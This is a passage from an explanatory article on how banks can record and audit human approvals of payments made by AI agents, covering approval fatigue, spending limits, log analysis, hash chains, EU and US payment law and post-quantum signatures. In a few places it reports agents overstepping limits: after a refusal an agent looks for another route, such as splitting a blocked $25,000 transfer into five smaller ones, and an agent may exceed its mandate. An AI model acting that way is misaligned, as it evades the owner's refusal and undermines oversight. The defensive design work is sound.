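The request should also leave out the agent's opinion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, even though the researchers had assigned that preference at random. If the bookkeeper's prompt said "recommended: approve", she would probably approve.

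Changing a warning's appearance kept the students' rejection rate at 76% instead of 55%. But bank customers who are used to a changing prompt may find it harder to recognise a fake one.

A grouped approval reduces the number of touches without leaving anything unsigned. The bank lists the payments in one record, and the bookkeeper signs the hash of the whole list:

```
APPROVE 4 PAYMENTS, TOTAL 27,610.00 USD
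1  NEW PAYEE  25,000.00  to 88120456
2                640.00  to 55310972
3                820.00  to 60284417
4              1,150.00  to 55310972
```

The list must name every item, or the approval could be used for a later invoice. It should be short and put new payees first, so that the approver doesn't miss anything unusual. Changes to the controls need their own requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. People seem to think harder about plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them, but some of those users probably just wanted the work done differently. A signed plan is also weaker evidence than a signed list unless it specifies every payment.

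A delay gives people a second chance to notice a mistake. The bank could hold the $25,000 until the next morning and send a notice to a phone that the agent can't reach. Vance and colleagues found that attention to warnings partly recovered after a day without them, so by morning the bookkeeper may notice a mistake she missed at two o'clock. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay, and cancelling should take one step.

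The bank should send such notices sparingly. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 90% of participants did not want a notification for every login. A delay also holds up urgent payments. A lack of objections isn't evidence of approval, because nobody may have read the notice.

A second approver offers limited protection against inattention. If two people each independently missed 86.4% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 75% would get past both (0.864 × 0.864). In practice, the second person may trust the first, or both may rely on the same false information, as all the signers at Bybit did when they relied on the same false web page. The second approver should therefore use a separate device and read the bank's record without seeing the first decision.

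Two-person approval works much better against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because one person's key is no longer enough. The bank should keep both signatures and record what each person had to check. Otherwise each can say that the other was responsible for checking the account number.

### The case for limits set in advance

A bank that refuses unsigned payments above $500 will refuse the four-hundredth as reliably as the first, while a person approving each one may tire. The bookkeeper can also choose the figure when nothing is urgent. A mandate that sets such limits is an alternative to constant prompts and to automatic reviewers that users can barely control. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the commercial agents they reviewed often offered only those two options.

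It works only if the limits settle the matter. Yan compared three designs with 113 people, who each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. People who could set rules beforehand blocked only 39.6%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. The "never" rules blocked everything they covered. (Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

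The objection to limits is that they weaken attribution, because the bookkeeper signs the limits and not each payment. An automatic reviewer may block a bad action, but it provides even less evidence because it leaves no signature from her.

This is a real loss, but asking for more touches may not make up for it. If the bookkeeper touched her key 60 times that day, usually within three seconds, she can reasonably argue that the touch for $25,000 was as automatic as the rest. Unnecessary requests therefore weaken the evidence from the important ones, and they are also unfair to her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have few of the tools they need to do it well. For small, recoverable payments, a limit records what she decided more accurately than a touch for each payment.

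### Signs of trouble in the logs

Suppose the bank's log contains these approvals (the entries are made up):

```
day   sent      signed    request                         answer
Thu   10:02:11  10:02:48  pay 1,150.00 to 55310972        approved
Thu   15:31:05  15:31:07  pay 2,400.00 to 60284417        approved
Thu   15:31:09  15:31:11  pay 25,000.00 to 88120456       approved
Fri   03:12:40  03:12:42  raise daily limit to 50,000.00  approved
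```

If the bank sends the description and the challenge together, the gap between the two times is the longest she can have spent reading. Two seconds is hardly enough to enter a PIN, let alone check an account number. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) reports a median of 6.9 seconds and a minimum of 1.15 across 16,851 approvals of phone login prompts, which need almost no reading. A run of identical two-second gaps could also mean that software is supplying the PIN and a relay is triggering the touch sensor. A gap of 37 seconds is less informative, since she may have been on a phone call.

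A near-total approval rate is harder to interpret, because a good agent might make few bad requests. If 2% of requests were wrong and she caught them all, the chance of no refusals in 300 would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. A bank that roughly knows the agent's error rate can use this calculation to judge whether she is checking. It could also send an occasional test request that moves no money, as long as it marks the resulting signature as a test in its records.

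Agents work through the night, so a request to change a limit at 03:12 is normal, but the bookkeeper's approval at that hour is suspicious unless she is travelling or working late. The bank should hold the change and call her in the morning.

The bank should also review refused requests and what the agent does next. CISA recommends investigating denied login prompts because someone else may already have the password. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a rejected $25,000 transfer might return as five transfers of $5,000. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A bank could similarly suspend the mandate after repeated refusals until the bookkeeper has found out what the agent was trying to do.

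## Keeping evidence that can hold a person to account

A dispute over the $25,000 may begin years after the payment, when the bookkeeper has changed jobs and her security key is lost. Suppose the bank's records show that she approved the transfer, she denies it, and an auditor has to decide in 2031. The auditor can't examine the key or see the screen she saw, and has little reason to take the bank's word, since the bank may have to refund the money. So on the day of the payment, the bank has to store everything an outsider would need to repeat its checks.

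### The approval record

For each approval, the bank should keep:

1. *The action text*, byte for byte, with its nonce and expiry time.
2. *The client data*, exactly as the browser returned it.
3. *The authenticator data.*
4. *The signature.*
5. *The public key*, with the credential's identifier and the name of the algorithm.
6. *The enrolment file*: the identity check, the attestation statement with its certificates, and a copy of the FIDO Metadata Service entry as it stood that day.
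7. *The rule that applied*: the version of the bank's approval policy, and the mandate if there was one.
8. *The display*: the text the bank sent, the device it went to, and any hash of the text that the device signed.
9. *The result*: when the bank paid, how much and to which account, or why it refused.

When the bookkeeper reports her device lost, the bank should keep her public key and mark it as retired, with the date. If the bank deletes the key, nobody can check the approvals she gave with it. This mistake is easy to make because removing a credential is a correct way to block logins, as in W3C's sample login flow.

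It should also keep the requests she refused or let expire. An unsigned $25 request from a minute before the $25,000 approval may be the only evidence that her screen showed something other than what she signed.

Storage is cheap, so the bank has no reason to economise on it. At 12 approvals a day and 250 working days a year, the bookkeeper would produce 3,000 records a year. Even at 10 kilobytes each, these records would take up 30 megabytes.

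### The auditor's check

With the record from the $25,000 transfer, the auditor can work through these comparisons:

```
1. SHA-256(action text)            = challenge in the client data
2. origin in the client data       = https://bank.example
3. authenticator data, bytes 1-32  = SHA-256("bank.example")
   authenticator data, byte 33     = 0x05  (touch and PIN)
4. Verify(public key,
          authenticator data || SHA-256(client data),
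          signature)               = valid
5. public key                      = key enrolled for bookkeeper-0173
6. payment made                    = 25,000.00 USD to 88120456,
                                     before 14:05 on 3 December 2026
```

The auditor can do the first four checks on any computer, without the bank's help. If they succeed, somebody used the matching private key to sign this text. For the fifth and sixth, the auditor has to trust the bank's enrolment file and its payment ledger, so most of the room for doubt about an honest-looking record is in those two checks.

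| Missing item | What the auditor can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Action text | What she approved. The ledger shows an amount and a payee, but nobody can guess the 16 random bytes of the nonce and so rebuild the text |
| Client data | That the signature belongs to this action, or which site asked for it |
| Authenticator data | That the key registered a touch and a PIN |
| Signature | Anything beyond what the bank wrote in its own log |
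| Public key | That the signature came from the key enrolled in her name |
| Enrolment file | Who held the key, and whether it was in hardware |
| Policy or mandate | Whether the bank should have asked for a signature at all |
| Display | Whether she could have seen the amount |
| Result | Whether the payment the bank made is the one she approved |

### Logs the bank can't quietly rewrite

The bank can't forge the bookkeeper's signature, but much of the record doesn't carry it. Suppose she cancels the agent's mandate by phone at 13:30, and the bank mistakenly lets the agent pay $80 at 16:20. A bank employee could hide the mistake by changing the recorded cancellation time to 16:40.

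A *hash chain* makes such a change harder. The bank adds each entry to the log together with the hash of everything before it:

```
h1 = SHA-256(h0 || "13:30 mandate cancelled by phone")
h2 = SHA-256(h1 || "14:10 balance viewed")
h3 = SHA-256(h2 || "16:20 paid 80.00 to 60284417")
```

Changing 13:30 to 16:40 changes h1, and therefore h2 and h3, but the bank can recompute all three in less than a second. The chain is useful only if somebody outside the bank already has a copy of the original h3, the *chain head*, and can show that the new log produces a different value.

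Ganesan proposes two kinds of witness for the agent's side of the record. The Agent Authenticator would write a signed log entry each time it signed or refused a request, and include the current chain head in every assertion, so that every service the agent dealt with would hold evidence of the log's history. It would also periodically register chain heads with a *transparency service*, an outside log that returns a receipt for each signed statement. If the owner of the Agent Authenticator's log later deleted an entry or showed different versions to different people, the receipts would expose it.

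A bank could use the first idea by putting its latest chain head in the action text. The bookkeeper's next signature would then cover that head, and the bank couldn't get her signature over a rewritten head. To use the second idea, the bank would publish only hashes, so no customer's payments would become public. The nonce also prevents anyone who suspects a payment from confirming it by hashing a guess at its details and comparing the result with the published hashes.

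If the bank registers a chain head every hour, an employee can still rewrite up to an hour of entries. More seriously, a witness can show that an entry hasn't changed since registration, but not that it was true, and can't detect an entry that the bank never made. Ganesan's design uses a signed heartbeat to reveal periods when the Agent Authenticator was switched off, and it labels file edits and other local actions as reported by the agent's own software. Ganesan calls the result tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. For the cancelled mandate, the simplest remedy is to send the bookkeeper a signed receipt at 13:30 for her to keep.

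The British Post Office scandal shows why a court should not simply accept an institution's log. Courts convicted more than 900 branch managers in cases that relied on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained errors that could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. The managers had no independent copy of their accounts with which to prove either problem.

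### Who has to prove what in EU payment law

The EU's current payment rules come from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015 and a technical regulation of 2018. For an online payment, a bank must normally use *strong customer authentication*, meaning at least two independent factors, such as a device and a PIN. It must also produce an authentication code that is specific to the amount and payee and becomes invalid if either changes. For a batch, the code covers the total and the listed payees. A signature over the hash of the action text fits this requirement well. The bank must also make the customer aware of the amount and payee and protect those details while they are displayed, which a key without a screen can't do.

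If a customer denies authorising a payment, PSD2 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and suffered no technical failure. A record that the payment instrument was used does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. However, PSD2 lets banks and business customers agree not to apply these rules, so the bookkeeper's employer may have given up this protection in the account terms.

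A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules. The European Parliament's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026) contains the agreed text, and several of its articles bear directly on the approval record:

- The bank must prove that the customer *authorised* the payment, where PSD2 spoke of authentication. Even strong customer authentication won't necessarily be enough.
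- A payment doesn't count as authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent.
- To refuse a refund for an unauthorised payment, the bank needs supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence. It must first invite the customer to explain what happened, and it can't treat silence alone as proof.
- The customer has up to 18 months from the debit to complain, but must do so without undue delay after discovering the problem.
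- The bank has to monitor payments for fraud, including signs of malware in the session. If it can't show the customer that the monitoring took place, it must refund the payment unless the customer acted fraudulently.

Because of the last point, the approval record should also include the monitoring result, which might be the only evidence about the bookkeeper's computer that anyone collected at the time.

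The change from authentication to authorisation was contentious. In its reaction, *PSR* (2024), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE warned of a "subjective approach". Parliament's earlier position had described permission as an intention based on full knowledge of the relevant facts, including the amount, recipient and purpose. No signature could prove that a customer had such knowledge and intent. The agreed article on authorisation refers only to consent. The bank has a better chance of proving consent, but it will still need evidence of what the customer saw.

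Mandates fit the new rules less well. Each payment an agent orders needs strong customer authentication unless an exemption applies, even if the customer has already signed a mandate. The rules make an exception for recurring transfers that the payee requests under an agreement with the payer, but the agent works for the payer. Today's rules also exempt payments to a list of trusted payees that the customer has confirmed with strong authentication, which would suit the bookkeeper's listed suppliers, but the European Banking Authority has yet to issue the new exemptions. If a bank uses an exemption and the payment was unauthorised, the customer bears no loss except in cases of fraud, so a bank that lets agents pay without a touch will carry more of the risk.

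The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, the regulation still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication. Sources differ slightly on when it will apply after that. *Ue*, a news agency report of the vote from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, gives 18 to 21 months from publication. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* gives 21 months from entry into force for most of the regulation and 27 for checks on payees' names. Either way, the new burden of proof won't apply before the middle of 2028.

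### Signature law and human oversight in the EU

Article 26 of the EU's eIDAS regulation requires an *advanced* electronic signature to be uniquely linked to the signatory, identify them, and reveal any later change to the signed data. It must also be made with a signing key that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control.

The bookkeeper's approvals could plausibly meet all four conditions. The hash reveals changes, the enrolment file identifies her, and a device-bound key with a PIN supports sole control. An agent that can operate the authenticator, or a colleague who knows the PIN, undermines that sole control.

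Only a *qualified* signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and an ordinary FIDO2 credential doesn't include that certificate. A court can't reject her approval merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but it can decide how much weight to give the approval.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Signing each action does not by itself meet any of these requirements, because a person can sign requests without reading them.

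An agent that pays a company's invoices probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Anyone relying on Article 14 should check the consolidated Act for the date that applies to their system.

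### Electronic agents in US law

American law had a category for software that acts without human review long before language models. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract isn't invalid solely because an *electronic agent* helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no individual reviewed what it did.

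Under section 9 of the uniform act, a signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party can show this in any manner, including by showing how effective a security procedure was. A valid assertion and a good enrolment file are strong evidence, but the bookkeeper can rebut them with evidence that somebody else used her key.

Most business payments fall under much harsher rules in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have also adopted. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, a payment order can bind the customer even if nobody authorised it. The customer can avoid liability by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who had got into its systems or obtained the means to breach the procedure from a source it controlled.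 Malware on the bookkeeper's laptop would make that very hard to prove. Consumers are better protected, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act puts the burden of proof on the bank.

So a European bank may need all nine parts of the record to show consent, while an American bank with a business customer may need little more than proof that it ran the agreed checks.

### Four disputes

The bank's customer is the company that employs the bookkeeper. Payment law determines whether the bank or the company loses the $25,000. Employment law and the company's own rules determine whether the bookkeeper has to answer to the company, and the record may help there even when it doesn't settle who loses the money.

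Suppose she claims that the screen falsely showed $25. If she used a screenless key on the agent's laptop, the record can't settle this. If she read the text on her phone and tapped the key there, she would have to argue that the phone was compromised too. Any remaining doubt counts against the bank under the new EU rules, because the bank must prove authorisation. Under Article 4A, it usually counts against the company. The case is harder if there was no attacker and the company's own agent misdescribed the payment. The EU text refers to a "third party", but a court might well treat an agent that the company chose and installed as the company's tool.

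If she claims that she had **lent the key** to a colleague, the record will look the same whichever of them touched the key, though leave records or the phone's location may support her. The company will struggle to call the payment unauthorised if it knew about the arrangement and wanted its invoices paid. If it didn't know, the EU text limits a customer's loss from a stolen or misappropriated credential to €50, but removes the limit if the bank proves gross negligence in keeping credentials safe. Lending both the key and the PIN may well count as gross negligence. In a dispute with her employer, the signature is evidence that she used the key, lent it, or lost control of it, unless someone cloned it.

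She might instead admit that she touched the key and say that **the approval was careless**. The record can settle almost everything, including what text her phone displayed, that she took two seconds to approve it, and how many requests she had already handled that day. Approving an accurate description counts as consent even if she barely read it, so the company will normally bear the loss. If a forged invoice deceived her, the new EU refund for impersonation won't help, because it protects only consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. The timings may still help her with her employer, because if the company made her approve 60 payments that day, it shares the blame for the one she missed.

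The last possibility is that **the agent exceeded its mandate**. The bank can check this by comparing the day's payments with the mandate. If the agent had spent $420 of its $500 and the bank paid another $95 without a fresh signature, the bank made the mistake and her mandate doesn't cover the payment. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) allows consent to a series of payments and treats any payment in the series after she withdraws that consent as unauthorised, so an honest record of the cancellation time is very important. If the payment was within the limits but broke an instruction that she gave only to the agent, the bank can rely on the mandate. The company would then have to take up the loss with whoever supplied the agent, and would need the agent's logs to do so.

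### When signatures age

The auditor's check in 2031 assumes that only the bookkeeper's key could have made the signature. Most security keys sign with elliptic-curve algorithms. W3C's sample registration code accepts two of these, EdDSA and ES256 (a form of ECDSA), as well as RSA. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break all three.

AI has made the question more pressing. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so it's unclear whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that security keys make. The two companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards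 in the first half of 2027. On 2 December, eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for everyone to adopt them as soon as possible, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

If someone learns to compute private keys from public ones, a thief could forge signatures using the bank's list of public keys, which is useless to thieves today. A forger in 2031 could write an action text for any amount, date it 2026, set the flags to 0x05 and sign it. The result would pass the auditor's first four comparisons. Genuine approvals would also be open to dispute, because the bookkeeper could claim that hers was forged this way.

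A *dated countersignature*, usually called a timestamp, deals with much of this. The bank hashes the whole approval record and sends the hash to an independent timestamp authority, which signs it together with the time. A forger in 2031 can make a signature, but can't obtain a timestamp from 2026. Since timestamps rely on signatures too, the bank has to renew them before their algorithm fails:

```
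2026:  T1 = Sign(authority's key,          SHA-256(record) || time)
2029:  T2 = Sign(new, stronger key,  SHA-256(record || T1) || time)
```

Suppose a record gets a timestamp, T1, in 2026, and T1 gets its own timestamp, T2, in 2029. In 2031, T2 shows that T1 existed in 2029, when people still trusted T1's algorithm, and T1 shows that the record existed in 2026. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a qualified timestamp gives the right time and that the data hasn't changed since.

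A timestamp gives only the latest time the signature could have been made. The nonce gives the earliest, but the bank chose the nonce, so a fresh value from the transparency service would be more convincing to an outsider.

The bank can protect its existing approvals in one step by hashing the whole archive and getting a timestamp on the hash. It would be sensible to do this now, with a timestamping authority that already uses a post-quantum signature. The archive should include the enrolment files, because manufacturers sign attestations with the same vulnerable kinds of algorithm. A copy of a chain head held by an outside witness also helps, because it depends on the hash function and not on any signature.

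Timestamps can't help if an attack already existed when the authority issued them. Anthropic points out that the newly found weaknesses "have always existed", and someone else may have found them earlier and kept quiet. That possibility is a weak argument for a bookkeeper disputing one supplier payment from 2026, but it would be stronger if the payment had been made a year after details of the weaknesses leaked.

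New approvals will eventually need new keys. FIDO2 identifies signature algorithms by number, so it can take a post-quantum one without a redesign. In 2023, Google and ETH Zurich demonstrated open-source security key firmware that combined ECDSA with Dilithium, the scheme that NIST later standardised as ML-DSA. The main practical difficulty is size:

| | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on the usual P-256 curve | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
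| ML-DSA-44, the smallest version | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |

CTAP only requires devices to support messages of up to 1,024 bytes, and the chip in a security key has little memory. The key, the browser and the bank's server must all support the new algorithm before anyone can use it. The bank will also have to replace any keys whose firmware can't be updated, such as YubiKeys.

Google's version combined two algorithms, a sensible precaution because a forger would have to break both. Newer schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system used HAWK, and it isn't one of the NIST standards.

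When post-quantum keys are available, the bank should enrol the bookkeeper's new key while it still trusts her old one. She can then use the old key to sign her approval of the new one, and the bank can timestamp that approval. If the bank waits until somebody has broken the old key's algorithm, a signature from that key will no longer prove that she approved the new one, and the bank will have to check her identity document again.
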